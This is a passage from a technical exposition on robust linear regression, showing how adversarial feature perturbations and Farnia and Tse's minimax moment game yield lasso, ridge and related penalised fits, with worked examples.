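Their example has one feature with values (2, 1, 0) and responses (1, 1, 1). The loss is the ℓ2 norm, and the absolute changes to the feature may add up to at most η. They say that the robust fit is 3/5 for every budget, while the penalised fits fill the interval between 0 and 3/5. The first of these claims is wrong. For β between 0 and 1 the third residual is the largest, so the adversary spends everything there, and the squared worst case is

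(1 − 2β)² + (1 − β)² + (1 + ηβ)².

The minimiser is (3 − η)/(5 + η²) for η < 3 and zero for η ≥ 3, so the robust fits fill the same interval as the penalised ones. With η = 1, for example, the robust fit is 1/3. For norm budgets like these, the robust and penalised paths always share at least one point, because β = 0 is the best choice when either the budget or the penalty is large enough.

Some robust fits cannot be obtained from the lasso at any penalty weight. Take three samples with features (1, 1), (1, 0) and (1, −1) and responses 6, 1 and 2. Least squares gives coefficients (3, 2). If each feature value may be wrong by up to 0.1, the robust fit is about (2.98, 1.73). The lasso with penalty weight λ lowers the first coefficient by λ/2 and the second by 3λ/4 until the second reaches zero. The lasso fit with the same first coefficient as the robust fit therefore has a second coefficient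 of about 1.96, not 1.73.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training in machine learning can also limit the change to every entry. To protect a model against small malicious changes to its inputs, the analyst fits it to samples that an adversary has altered. In linear regression, the adversary may move the features of each sample by a vector dᵢ with ‖dᵢ‖ ≤ δ, and the analyst minimises the resulting mean squared error. With the ℓ∞ norm, this constraint means that no entry can change by more than δ. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) compares the resulting fits with those of lasso and ridge.

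Moving the features by dᵢ changes the residual from rᵢ to rᵢ − dᵢᵀβ. The largest possible value of |dᵢᵀβ| is δ‖β‖_*, where ‖·‖_* is the dual of the norm that limits the changes, and the adversary picks the sign that enlarges the residual. Each sample has its own budget, so the adversary can do this everywhere at once, and the worst-case mean squared error is

(1/n) Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + δ‖β‖_*)².

Expanding the square gives

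(1/n)‖y − Xβ‖₂² + 2δ‖β‖_* · (1/n)Σᵢ|rᵢ| + δ²‖β‖_*².

The middle term multiplies the norm of the coefficients by the mean absolute residual, which also depends on β. The same coefficients therefore add more to the objective when they fit the data badly, so no fixed function of β can replace the adversary. In the example with ℓ∞ changes of δ = 0.5, the objective is 4.5² = 20.25 at (4, 1), about 14.44 at (2.5, 0), and 14.25 at the minimum, (3, 0).

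With c = √n δ, the column adversary of the previous section gives almost the same worst-case mean squared error as adversarial training with ℓ∞ changes. The two expressions differ only in the middle term, which contains the root mean square of the residuals for the column adversary and their mean absolute value for adversarial training. The root mean square makes the expression a perfect square, whose root is the square-root lasso objective, whereas the mean absolute value does so only if all residuals have the same size.

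Squaring the errors causes the complication. If the statistician minimised the mean absolute error against the same adversary, the worst case would be (1/n)Σᵢ|rᵢ| + δ‖β‖_*, with a fixed penalty for any norm. This is again the case p = 1, and Bertsimas and Copenhaver credit the result to Xu and colleagues.

### When the fit is still a lasso or ridge fit

In data on 442 diabetes patients with ten features, Ribeiro and colleagues find that the path of fits under ℓ∞ changes is almost indistinguishable from the lasso path. The fits under ℓ2 changes resemble ridge fits, except that all coefficients become exactly zero at a finite budget δ. Whichever norm limits the changes, this happens once δ reaches ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁, where the numerator uses that same norm.

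To explain the resemblance, they look for conditions under which the mean absolute residual stops depending on β. Let s be the vector of signs of the residuals at the robust fit. As long as the signs do not change, the mean absolute residual is sᵀ(y − Xβ)/n. If Xᵀs = 0, this equals sᵀy/n, a constant. The norm of the coefficients then has a constant multiplier, and Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the robust fit, if it leaves no residual at zero, also minimises

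(1/n)‖y − Xβ‖₂² + (δ‖β‖_* + sᵀy/n)².

The added term depends on β only through its norm, so the fit is a lasso fit under ℓ∞ changes and a ridge fit under ℓ2 changes, for some λ that depends on the data.

The condition Xᵀs = 0 means that each feature has the same sum over the samples with positive residuals as over those with negative residuals. The three-sample counterexample violates this condition because its first feature is 1 in every sample and two of the three residuals are positive. Lowering the first coefficient therefore raises the mean absolute residual, so the robust fit hardly shrinks that coefficient and shrinks the second one more.

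Ribeiro and colleagues also give a condition that is easier to check. Suppose the features average zero, all responses are positive, and the coefficients are so small that every prediction stays below its response. All residuals are then positive, so Xᵀs = 0. Because the condition requires every prediction to be too low, it does not apply once the analyst centres the responses or adds a constant term to the model.

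For other data they give an approximate argument that Xᵀs/n should be close to zero in large samples if the distribution of the features is symmetric around zero. This requires signs that do not depend on the features, which fails under heavy shrinkage because part of each feature's effect stays in the residual. The explanation is simpler when the features and noise are normal. The residual of every linear rule is then also normal, so its mean absolute value is about 0.80 times its root mean square. The objective therefore depends on β only through the mean squared error and the norm, and it increases with both. The best β must have the smallest error possible for its norm, which makes it a lasso fit under ℓ∞ changes.

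In the four-sample example every robust fit under ℓ∞ changes is also a lasso fit, but the budget and the lasso weight do not move together:

| Budget δ | Robust fit | Lasso weight λ with the same fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (3.28, 0.28) | 1.44 |
| 0.33 to 0.5 | (3, 0) | 2 |
| 0.6 | (2.5, 0) | 3 |
| 0.89 to just below 1 | (1, 0) | 6 |
| above 1 | (0, 0) | 8 or more |

The fit stays at (3, 0) over a range of budgets because it predicts the fourth response, −3, exactly. The absolute value |r₄| has a kink at zero, so any move away from an exact prediction immediately increases it. The fit also stays at (1, 0) for a range of budgets, because there it predicts the second response exactly. At δ = 1 it drops to zero.

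### Exact fits with more features than samples

When there are more features than samples, a linear rule can usually predict every response exactly, and the kinks in the robust loss can keep all the residuals at zero at once. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, proved that this happens for every small enough positive budget. The robust fit is then the minimum-norm interpolator, the β with the smallest ‖β‖_* among those that satisfy Xβ = y. Lasso and ridge only approach such fits as λ tends to zero.

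The difference appears even with a single sample, here with features (2, 1), response 4 and ℓ∞ changes. The first feature changes the prediction more per unit of coefficient, so the best coefficients are (b, 0) for some b between 0 and 2, and the root of the objective is 4 − 2b + δb. If δ < 2, this decreases until b = 2, where the prediction is exact. If δ > 2, it increases from b = 0, so the best b is 0. The lasso instead gives b = 2 − λ/8 for λ up to 16, and its prediction is inexact for every positive λ.

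The 2023 paper gives the exact threshold for any number of samples, provided that the rows of X are linearly independent. Let α̂ be the vector that maximises αᵀy subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1. The minimum-norm interpolator is a robust fit if and only if

0 < δ ≤ 1/(n maxᵢ|α̂ᵢ|).

The number α̂ᵢ is the rate at which the smallest norm changes as the response yᵢ changes. Fitting response i with a small error e therefore lowers the norm by at most |α̂ᵢ|e. The lower norm reduces the objective by at most 2δ²‖β‖_*|α̂ᵢ|e, while the error increases it by 2δ‖β‖_*e/n. The error can lower the objective overall only if δ|α̂ᵢ| exceeds 1/n, and at the threshold the sample with the largest |α̂ᵢ| is about to meet this condition.

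The 2022 paper claimed a simpler guarantee, that the robust fit interpolates whenever δ is below the smallest non-zero absolute entry of X, but this is false in general. For example, if two samples have features (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1) and responses 1 and 0.5, the smallest absolute entry is 1, but the threshold for interpolation under ℓ∞ changes is 0.5.

The result is a reason to regard some interpolating rules as robust. If an adversary moves the features of a new case by at most δ′, the root of the expected squared error rises by at most δ′‖β‖_*, and the minimum-norm interpolator has the smallest ‖β‖_* of all exact fits. In simulations with 60 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the threshold rises as features are added. But the minimised norm has to match the attack. Their bound on the damage from ℓ∞ changes grows with √d for the interpolator with the smallest ℓ2 norm.

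An exact fit also reproduces the noise in the responses, and a small budget does not prevent this. On genetic data from 504 lines of wheat, with 1,000 features, the lasso and adversarial training with well-chosen budgets predicted new cases much better than the interpolator with the smallest ℓ1 norm. The difference nearly vanished as the number of features grew. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) studies the harm interpolation can do in nonparametric regression, where the rule need not be linear, when an adversary changes the features of future cases.

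### Solving and extending the problem

Fast lasso algorithms do not apply directly to the objective because it is not a fixed penalty added to the squared error. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, reduce the problem to a series of ridge regressions. They use the fact that, for positive a and b, (a + b)² is the smallest value of a²/w + b²/(1 − w) over weights w between 0 and 1. Splitting each sample's term this way into its residual and the individual coefficients leaves only squares. With the weights fixed, the problem is a ridge regression with a separate weight for each sample and each coefficient. The algorithm solves this regression, updates the weights and repeats.

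On the full wheat data this took less than five minutes, while a general-purpose solver had not finished after a day. Adversarial training under ℓ∞ changes also predicted better than a cross-validated lasso on all seven data sets tested, when the features of the test cases were moved by up to 0.2. Its advantage ranged from large to slight. The share of variance explained was 0.18 against the lasso's −0.37 on one data set, and 0.43 against 0.39 on another.

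*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) extends the thresholds to adversaries who share a budget across samples. If the budget caps the average p-th power of the movements at δᵖ, the zero fit is optimal once

δ ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖/(n^(1/p)‖y‖_q), with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

As p tends to infinity, this threshold approaches the one for a separate budget per sample, which is 1 in the four-sample example under ℓ∞ changes. For p = 2, the threshold in the same example is about 0.87, the weight at which the square-root lasso sets every coefficient to zero. A later section derives the penalties that such shared budgets produce.

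Other work applies adversarial training beyond regression. *Explainable Learning Based Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2025) uses it to recover a signal from indirect, noisy measurements, and proves that, if the signals have a finite second moment, the method converges as the budget tends to zero. For neural-network classifiers, *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) relates ℓ∞ changes to a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the network's gradient, averaged over the data, plus a term for the network's complexity. A linear classifier's gradient is its coefficient vector at every point, so the average is ‖β‖₁. In a non-linear network the gradient varies from point to point, and the penalty favours networks whose gradient is zero at many data points and sparse near the boundary between the classes.

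## An adversary who may shift only certain moments

The adversaries in the last two sections alter the recorded features. Farnia and Tse study one who leaves the features as recorded but chooses how the response depends on them. They start from the problem that a sample is rarely large enough to estimate a whole distribution. If a trait may depend on three million genetic markers with three possible values each, there are 3^3,000,000 combinations of markers, and any sample contains only a tiny fraction of them. The usual remedy is to consider only a simple family of prediction rules, such as linear ones, and fit them to the sample. Farnia and Tse allow any rule, but judge each by its worst error over all distributions that share a few well-estimated averages with the sample.

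### The rules of the game

Let m = (1/n)Xᵀy be the vector of observed cross-moments. The adversary may choose any joint distribution P of features and response that meets three conditions:

- The features have their observed distribution, so each recorded feature vector has probability 1/n.
- The cross-moments are close to the observed ones: ‖E_P[YX] − m‖ ≤ ε in some norm.
- The second moment of the response has a cap: E_P[Y²] ≤ ρ².

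The statistician chooses a function ψ of the features, linear or not, and solves

minimise over ψ the maximum over P in 𝒫 of E_P[(Y − ψ(X))²],

where 𝒫 is the set of distributions that meet the conditions. Without the cap on E[Y²], the adversary could add noise of any variance to the response without moving the cross-moments, and every rule would have an infinite worst-case error. Farnia and Tse's general treatment caps the second moment separately at each value of the features, with consequences that a later section describes. A single overall cap makes the derivation simpler. Let ρ² be at least the observed average of Y², so that 𝒫 contains the observed distribution.

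In the four-sample example, the observed cross-moments are (4, 1) and the average of Y² is 21. Suppose the adversary may move each cross-moment by at most 1, and ρ² = 21. The budget alone would allow a first cross-moment from 3 to 5 and a second from 0 to 2. But a response with cross-moments (a, b) has a mean square of at least a² + b² here, so the cap of 21 on the mean square rules out some of these pairs and keeps the first cross-moment from exceeding √21, or about 4.58. Within these limits, the adversary may replace the single recorded response at each of the four points with any distribution of responses.

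### From maximum entropy to conditional variance

The method for solving this game grew out of a rule for choosing a probability distribution. In 1957 Jaynes proposed that someone who knows only certain averages of a distribution should choose the distribution with those averages that has the greatest Shannon entropy. Shannon entropy, −Σ p(x) log p(x), measures how uncertain an outcome is. Many people found the rule useful, but its justification remained in dispute.

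Topsøe gave a justification in 1979 using a game. A forecaster announces probabilities q, an opponent picks a distribution P with the required averages, and the forecaster's loss is −log q(x) when the outcome is x. A forecaster who knew P would announce P, and the expected loss would be its Shannon entropy. Topsøe showed that a forecaster who does not know P minimises the worst-case expected loss by announcing the maximum-entropy distribution. This distribution's log-probabilities are typically a linear function of the quantities whose averages are fixed, so the expected loss is the same for every allowed P.

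Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, extend this result to other losses. They define the entropy of a distribution as the smallest expected loss achievable by someone who knows the distribution. Under squared error, the best prediction is the mean and its expected loss is the variance, so variance replaces Shannon entropy. They prove that, under broad conditions, the maximum-entropy distribution and the decision with the smallest worst-case loss form a saddle point. They take no position on whether people should decide this way, and warn that all minimax approaches have problems.

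In these games the decision maker observes no features before deciding. Berger, Della Pietra and Della Pietra had brought features into the maximum-entropy method in 1996 by deriving logistic regression from maximising the average Shannon entropy of Y given X. Farnia and Tse combine the two lines of work in their principle of maximum conditional entropy, which selects the distribution in 𝒫 under which Y is hardest to predict from X and uses the best prediction rule for that distribution. Under squared error the conditional entropy is E[Var(Y|X)], the expected conditional variance of the response. Mazuelas, Shen and Pérez built a family of classifiers on the generalised principle in *Generalized Maximum Entropy for Supervised Classification* (2020).

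### Exchanging the minimum and the maximum

In the original problem, the statistician commits to a rule and the adversary responds. The principle reverses this order, so the adversary first commits to a distribution P and the statistician responds with the best rule for P, which under squared error is the conditional mean E[Y|X]. Moving second can only help the statistician, so the reversed problem's value is never larger than the original's. It can be smaller, in which case the principle would give the wrong rule.

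A case without features shows how a gap can arise. Suppose the adversary has only two distributions: Y is always 1, or Y is always −1. If the adversary commits first, the statistician can predict Y with no error. If the statistician commits first, the best prediction is 0 and the error is 1. The gap closes if the adversary may also mix the two distributions, because when 1 and −1 are equally likely, even a statistician who moves second has an error of at least 1.

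The uncertainty set must therefore be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. The set 𝒫 is convex. A mixture of two allowed distributions has the same features as both. Its cross-moments are a weighted average of theirs, so they stay within the budget, and its second moment stays under the cap.

Farnia and Tse prove two versions of the exchange. The first assumes a bounded loss, finitely many possible features and responses, a closed and convex 𝒫, and a closed set of achievable losses. Under these assumptions, some best rule for the maximum-entropy distribution also has the smallest worst-case loss. Squared error is unbounded when the response is unbounded, so regression needs the second version. This assumes that 𝒫 is convex, that every distribution in 𝒫 has a best rule, that these rules vary continuously with the distribution, and that some P* in 𝒫 maximises conditional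 entropy. Every best rule for P* then has the smallest worst-case loss.

The proof for squared error is short. Write R(P, ψ) for the expected error of rule ψ under P, and let g* be the conditional mean of Y under P*. Take any other P in 𝒫, and let P_t be the mixture that gives weight t to P and 1 − t to P*. Both have the same feature distribution, so the conditional mean g_t under P_t is the same mixture of the two conditional means. Then

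R(P_t, g_t) ≤ R(P*, g*) ≤ R(P*, g_t).

The first inequality holds because no allowed distribution has a larger conditional variance than P*, and the second because g* is the best rule for P*. R(P_t, g_t) is a weighted average of R(P, g_t) and R(P*, g_t), so R(P, g_t) cannot exceed R(P*, g_t). As t tends to zero, g_t tends to g*, so R(P, g*) ≤ R(P*, g*) for every allowed P. Since g* is also the best rule for P*, P* and g* form a saddle point.

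Continuity matters because, when a loss lacks it, finding the hardest distribution may not identify the safest rule. Suppose the task is to guess a yes-or-no outcome and the loss is 1 for a wrong guess. Grünwald and Dawid note that the maximum-entropy distribution is then a fair coin, against which every guess does equally well. But only guessing yes or no with equal probability keeps the worst-case error rate at one half. Squared error avoids this ambiguity because the best guess is the mean, and each distribution has only one.

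### The adversary's problem under squared error

Let g(x) = E[Y|X = x] be the regression function that the adversary chooses. The quantity it maximises is

E[Var(Y|X)] = E[Y²] − E[g(X)²].

The cross-moments depend on the distribution only through g, since E[YX] = E[g(X)X]. The adversary can therefore add noise with mean zero at each feature value without using up any of its budget, and it does so until E[Y²] reaches ρ². It remains to choose g:

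minimise E[g(X)²] subject to ‖E[g(X)X] − m‖ ≤ ε.

The adversary wants the predictable part of the response to be as small as the cross-moments permit.

The best g is linear. Take any g within the budget and let βᵀx be its least-squares approximation at the observed points. The remainder g(x) − βᵀx is orthogonal to every feature, so g and βᵀx have the same cross-moments. The remainder is also orthogonal to βᵀx, which gives

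E[g(X)²] = E[(βᵀX)²] + E[(g(X) − βᵀX)²].

By dropping the remainder, the adversary lowers the mean square at no cost to its budget.

Lagrange duality then identifies the coefficients. Write w for the cross-moments, and attach a vector of multipliers, called 2β for convenience, to the constraint w = E[g(X)X]. The Lagrangian is

E[g(X)²] + 2βᵀ(w − E[g(X)X]), with ‖w − m‖ ≤ ε.

For fixed β, the minimisation splits into two parts:

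- At each feature vector x, the expression g(x)² − 2g(x)βᵀx is smallest when g(x) = βᵀx, where it equals −(βᵀx)².
- Over the permitted w, the smallest value of 2βᵀw is 2βᵀm − 2ε‖β‖_*, by the definition of the dual norm.

Together they give

2βᵀm − (1/n)‖Xβ‖₂² − 2ε‖β‖_*.

For every β, this number is a lower bound on the mean square of any g within the budget. The problem is convex and the observed data satisfy its constraints, so the largest lower bound equals the minimum. Subtracting it from ρ² gives the value of the game:

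max E[Var(Y|X)] = min over β of {(1/n)‖y − Xβ‖₂² + 2ε‖β‖_*} + ρ² − (1/n)‖y‖₂².

The last two terms do not depend on β, so the safest rule is β̂ᵀx, where β̂ minimises the mean squared error plus 2ε times the dual norm of β. With ε = 0 this is ordinary least squares. With ε > 0 the norm chosen for the cross-moments determines the penalty. For instance, limiting the largest shift gives the lasso penalty. The column adversary of Xu and colleagues led to the root of the squared error, and the statistician needed the data to convert that adversary's budget into a lasso weight, whereas here the budget ε gives the weight 2ε directly.

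In the example the two features are uncorrelated and their squares average one, so the mean square of β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ is β₁² + β₂² and the coefficients equal the cross-moments. The adversary moves both cross-moments as far towards zero as it can, from (4, 1) to (3, 0), and the regression function becomes 3X₁. Its mean square is 9, which leaves 21 − 9 = 12 for noise. One distribution that achieves this gives each of two responses probability one half at every point:

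| Features | Recorded response | Adversary's two responses | Their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 7 | 6.46 and −0.46 | 3 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 6.46 and −0.46 | 3 |
| (−1, 1) | −5 | 0.46 and −6.46 | −3 |
| (−1, −1) | −3 | 0.46 and −6.46 | −3 |

The statistician's safest rule is also 3X₁. Its mean squared error on the recorded data is 6 and the penalty is 2 × 1 × 3 = 6, which add up to the worst-case error of 12. The adversary could spread the noise differently over the four points, since only the noise's average variance matters.

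### The general theorem and a factor of two

Farnia and Tse prove the duality for any loss with an entropy H. They describe the response by a vector θ(Y) of functions of Y, and give the cross-moments of the features with each entry θᵢ(Y) their own budget εᵢ. Let

F(z) = max over distributions of Y of {H(Y) + zᵀE[θ(Y)]}.

Their theorem states that

max over P in 𝒫 of H(Y|X) = min over A of {E[F(AX) − θ(Y)ᵀAX] + Σᵢ εᵢ‖Aᵢ‖_*},

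where the expectation on the right is the average over the data and Aᵢ is row i of the matrix A. If F is differentiable, the mean of θ(Y) at x under the adversary's distribution is the gradient of F at Ax. The proof follows the same route as above. The maximisation splits into a separate problem at each feature value, which produces F, and a problem over the cross-moments, which produces the dual norms.

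For squared error θ(Y) is Y itself, and A has a single row, a. The entropy is the variance, so a distribution with mean μ and second moment ρ² contributes ρ² − μ² + zμ. This is largest at μ = z/2, and hence F(z) = ρ² + z²/4, provided that |z/2| is at most ρ. If ρ is large enough for this to hold at every observed point, the right-hand side becomes

min over a of {(1/n) Σᵢ [(aᵀxᵢ)²/4 − yᵢaᵀxᵢ] + ε‖a‖_*} + ρ².

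The prediction at x is aᵀx/2, so Farnia and Tse's coefficient vector a is twice the vector of regression coefficients β. Substituting a = 2β gives the objective derived above, including the weight 2ε. In the example, a = (6, 0) and β = (3, 0). Mistaking a for β would double every prediction and make the penalty weight appear to be ε.

With the logarithmic loss, the theorem yields logistic regression with a dual-norm penalty. With a loss that counts misclassifications, it yields a new classifier, which Farnia and Tse call the maximum entropy machine. Finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors on a sample is in general computationally intractable, but the game leads to a convex problem. The resulting rule chooses between the classes at random when a case lies near the boundary. In tests against five other classifiers, the maximum entropy machine had the lowest error, alone or tied,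 on four of six data sets.

### A direct check for linear rules

A statistician who has already decided on a linear rule can find the penalty without duality. In the moment formula for its expected squared error, E[Y²] is at most ρ², and a permitted shift of the cross-moments adds at most 2ε‖β‖_*. The worst-case error is therefore at most

(1/n)‖y − Xβ‖₂² + 2ε‖β‖_* + ρ² − (1/n)‖y‖₂²,

the same expression that the game minimises.

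This bound is exact for every β if the columns of X are linearly independent and ρ² is large enough. Both conditions are necessary because the adversary must find a response that has the shifted cross-moments. Suppose the data contain one feature twice. Any response has the same cross-moment with both copies, so the adversary gains nothing by shifting the cross-moments against the rule with coefficients 1 and −1, which always predicts zero. The formula still adds 2ε times the norm of (1, −1). The second condition fails in the earlier example, where a rule with a negative first coefficient does worst when the first cross-moment is 5. A response with that cross-moment has a mean square of at least 25, which exceeds the cap of 21.

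Neither problem affects the fit. The conditions for a minimum at β̂ state that

(1/n)XᵀXβ̂ = m − εs, where ‖s‖ ≤ 1 and sᵀβ̂ = ‖β̂‖_*.

The left-hand side is the vector of cross-moments of a response with conditional mean β̂ᵀx, and the right-hand side is the shift that most damages the rule β̂ᵀx. So if the adversary chooses this response, with enough noise to reach the cap, the bound is exact at β̂. The rule β̂ᵀx is also the best one against this response, so the rule and the response form a saddle point.

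This argument confirms the solution of the whole game without a general minimax theorem. Grünwald and Dawid use the same kind of argument when certain averages are fixed exactly. In regression, this is the case ε = 0 with E[Y²] also held at its observed value. The expected error of any given linear rule is then the same under every allowed distribution, and least squares is the best rule against one of them.

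### Linearity as a result

The direct check shows which linear rule is safest. The game adds that no non-linear rule is safer. Let P* again be the adversary's choice, with conditional mean β̂ᵀx. Under P* a rule ψ has error

E[Var(Y|X)] + E[(ψ(X) − β̂ᵀX)²],

where the first term is the value of the game. Any rule whose predictions differ from β̂ᵀx at an observed point therefore has a larger worst-case error, by at least the mean squared difference between the predictions.

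The difference can be much larger than this minimum. In the example, the rule 4X₁ + X₂ + 2X₁X₂ reproduces all four responses exactly. But the adversary can choose Y = 3X₁ − 3.46X₁X₂, which has cross-moments (3, 0) and a mean square of 21. The error of the exact rule is then 1 + 1 + 5.46² ≈ 31.9, whereas the worst-case error of the rule 3X₁ is 12. Adding even a small interaction term γX₁X₂ to the rule 3X₁ raises its worst-case error by γ² + 6.93|γ|, because the uncertainty set does not limit how Y varies with X₁X₂ and the adversary can always give the interaction in Y the opposite sign.

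The linear form thus comes from the choice of moments. *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss* (Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald, 2022) makes the same point about classification. Its problem allows any classification rule, but the functions whose averages are constrained determine the form of the solution. If the analyst in the example adds X₁X₂ as a third feature, with the same budget of 1 for its cross-moment, the safest rule becomes 3X₁ + X₁X₂. The worst-case error falls from 12 to 11 because the adversary has fewer distributions to choose from.

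Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, criticise moment-based sets because they contain distributions far from the data even when the budgets are close to zero, which can make the estimator too cautious. This criticism has little force for linear rules, because their squared error depends only on second moments.

It has more force for a statistician who could have used a non-linear rule. If the example had a thousand samples at each of the four points, with average responses of 7, 1, −5 and −3 and little variation around them, the interaction would be beyond reasonable doubt. Yet even with ε = 0 the adversary could reverse its sign, and the safest rule would still ignore it. The game therefore justifies a linear rule for someone who trusts only the chosen moments, but it gives no reason to ignore other patterns that the data establish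 equally well.

### Predictions at new points

Every allowed distribution places all its probability on the recorded feature vectors, so predictions at other points don't affect the worst-case error. In the example, the first feature is always 1 or −1, so the rules 3X₁ and 3X₁³ agree on all four samples. Both have a worst-case error of 12, but for a new case with X₁ = 2 they predict 6 and 24. The formula β̂ᵀx is the simplest way to extend the solution to new points, but that choice needs a justification from outside the game.

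When there are more features than samples, the result about linearity can become trivial. If the rows of X are linearly independent, any list of n predictions can be matched by a linear rule, so every rule agrees with a linear one at the observed points. Many coefficient vectors then give the same predictions on the data and different ones elsewhere. The penalised problem selects one with the smallest dual norm, but they all have the same worst-case error over 𝒫.

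Fixing the features also limits what the value of the game can guarantee. Mazuelas and colleagues point out that an uncertainty set of this kind does not contain the true distribution for any finite sample, because the true features do not take only the recorded values in the recorded proportions. The worst-case error of 12 is therefore not an upper bound on the expected error for new cases. They also show that in classification such a game is equivalent to minimising the average of a substitute loss over the training data, with an ℓ1 penalty when each moment has its own interval. The duality for squared error likewise reduces the regression game to penalised least squares, and a guarantee for new cases needs a further result, such as the generalisation bound that Farnia and Tse prove.

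Mazuelas and colleagues instead drop the condition on the features and keep only the intervals for the moments. If the intervals are wide enough, the set contains the true distribution with any desired probability, and the worst-case error is then an upper bound on the true error. But an average over the samples in the objective becomes a maximum over all possible feature values. Regression with unbounded features would also need a limit on E[XXᵀ]. Otherwise the adversary could give a tiny probability to enormous feature values with response zero, which would leave the cross-moments unchanged and make the error of every non-zero linear rule infinite.

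Another option is to fix the features at their true distribution, as Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, do for a family of classification losses. Their uncertainty set can contain the true distribution, and the intervals for the moments again produce an ℓ1 penalty, with a separate weight for each coefficient. For squared error the derivation above goes through with one change. The objective becomes, up to a constant,

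E[(βᵀX)²] − 2βᵀm + 2ε‖β‖_*,

where the expectation now refers to the true distribution of the features. The linear rule is then the safest at essentially every feature value that can occur, and not only at the recorded ones. If the true cross-moments lie within ε of m and the true E[Y²] is at most ρ², the value of the game also bounds the expected error on new cases. The true feature distribution is usually unknown, but a statistician can approximate it with a large collection of cases whose features are on record and whose responses are not.

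## From the moment budget to lasso, ridge and group lasso

The previous section left open which norm limits the shift in the cross-moments. Whatever norm the analyst picks, the safest rule minimises

(1/n)‖y − Xβ‖₂² + 2ε‖β‖_*.

The four-sample example shows how the choice of norm affects the fit. Because its features are uncorrelated and have mean square one, the adversary picks the permitted vector of cross-moments closest to the origin, and that vector is also the β that minimises the worst-case loss. In all the examples below, E[Y²] is capped at its observed value of 21.

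### A separate limit on each feature

If the adversary may shift each cross-moment independently by at most ε, the shift is bounded in the ℓ∞ norm. The dual norm is ℓ1, so the rule with the smallest worst-case loss is the lasso fit with λ = 2ε.

With ε = 1.5, the permitted vectors in the example form a square centred on (4, 1), with the first cross-moment between 2.5 and 5.5 and the second between −0.5 and 2.5. The point of this square closest to the origin is (2.5, 0), which is the lasso fit with λ = 3. Its mean squared error on the recorded data is 7.25 and its penalty is 7.5, so its worst-case error is 14.75. Least squares has a lower error on the recorded data, 4, but a higher worst-case error, 19. The adversary causes this by moving the cross-moments to (2.5, −0.5), which gives the second feature a cross-moment of the opposite sign to its coefficient.

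The second coefficient is zero because the adversary's budget is large enough to erase the second feature's correlation with the response. A statistician who used that feature would be relying on a relationship that may not exist. The first cross-moment is too large to erase, so the first feature stays in the model with a smaller coefficient.

Farnia and Tse use the game to choose features by asking which set of at most k features allows the smallest worst-case error. In general this means searching over subsets, but if the lasso fit for the given budget has at most k non-zero coefficients, it solves the problem, because no rule of any kind has a smaller worst-case error. In the example with ε = 1.5, X₁ is therefore the best single feature. With ε = 0.5 the lasso fit is (3.5, 0.5), which uses both features and so doesn't show which single feature is best.

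### Correlated features

When features are correlated, the adversary can make a feature useless by bringing its cross-moment to the value that the other features already account for, which need not be zero.

Suppose two features have mean square one and an average product of 0.5, with cross-moments (4, 2.4) and ε = 1. Least squares gives about (3.73, 0.53). The adversary cannot reduce the second cross-moment from 2.4 to zero, but it can reduce it to 1.5. Because the features are correlated, the response 3X₁ has exactly this cross-moment with the second feature. The adversary chooses the cross-moments (3, 1.5), and the lasso fit is (3, 0).

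The lasso can also give a nonzero coefficient to a feature that is uncorrelated with the response. With cross-moments (4, 0), for example, the fit is about (3.33, −0.67). The adversary would make the response 3X₁ if it could, but that requires a second cross-moment of 1.5, and the budget allows only 1. The second feature helps the fit by correcting for the part of the first that does not predict the response.

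Both cases follow from the lasso's conditions for a minimum, stated in an earlier section. *On the LASSO and its Dual* (Osborne, Presnell and Turlach, 2000) derives these conditions without using an adversary. In the moment game, they mean that the gap between the observed cross-moment and the one implied by the fitted rule is at most ε for every feature, and exactly ε for every feature in the model. Osborne and colleagues also point out that all coefficients are zero once the penalty is large enough. In the game, this happens when ε reaches the largest observed cross-moment, which is 4 in the example, because the adversary can then set every cross-moment to zero.

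If there are more features than samples, several coefficient vectors may be optimal. Osborne and colleagues show that Xᵀr̂, where r̂ is the residual vector, is the same for all of them. The adversary's cross-moments are therefore unique, and any feature on which the adversary uses less than its full budget has a zero coefficient in every optimal fit. Ryan Tibshirani (2013) notes in *The lasso problem and uniqueness* that the lasso solution is unique with probability one when the features are continuous measurements.

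### A limit on the length of the shift

If the adversary can instead choose any shift whose Euclidean length is at most ε, the penalty becomes 2ε‖β‖₂. With ε = 1.5, the permitted cross-moments form a disc of radius 1.5 around (4, 1). The point of the disc closest to the origin is about (2.545, 0.636), on the line from the centre to the origin. The worst-case error is about 14.12, slightly less than for the separate limits, because the disc fits inside the square.

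This adversary gains more by shrinking both cross-moments in proportion, which lowers the mean square of the predictable part to 6.88, than by erasing the second. Erasing it would take 1 of the adversary's 1.5 units, but the remaining budget would then reduce the first cross-moment only to 2.88, and the mean square would be 8.31. This trade-off does not arise when the cross-moments have separate limits.

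Farnia and Tse call the result ridge regression, although the ridge penalty is the square of the norm. As the first section showed, the two penalties give the same non-zero fits with different weights. For the moment game, the fit β̂ with budget ε > 0 also minimises

(1/n)‖y − Xβ‖₂² + μ‖β‖₂², with μ = ε/‖β̂‖₂.

The gradient of 2ε‖β‖₂ is 2εβ/‖β‖₂ and that of μ‖β‖₂² is 2μβ. They agree at β̂ when μ = ε/‖β̂‖₂, so β̂ satisfies the condition for a minimum in both problems. In the example, ‖β̂‖₂ is about 2.623 and μ is about 0.572. Ridge then divides (4, 1) by 1.572, which gives (2.545, 0.636) as before. Conversely, the ridge fit with weight μ is the safest rule for the budget ε = μ‖β̂‖₂. As ε rises from zero to the length of the observed cross-moments, μ rises from zero to infinity, so the game produces every ridge fit.

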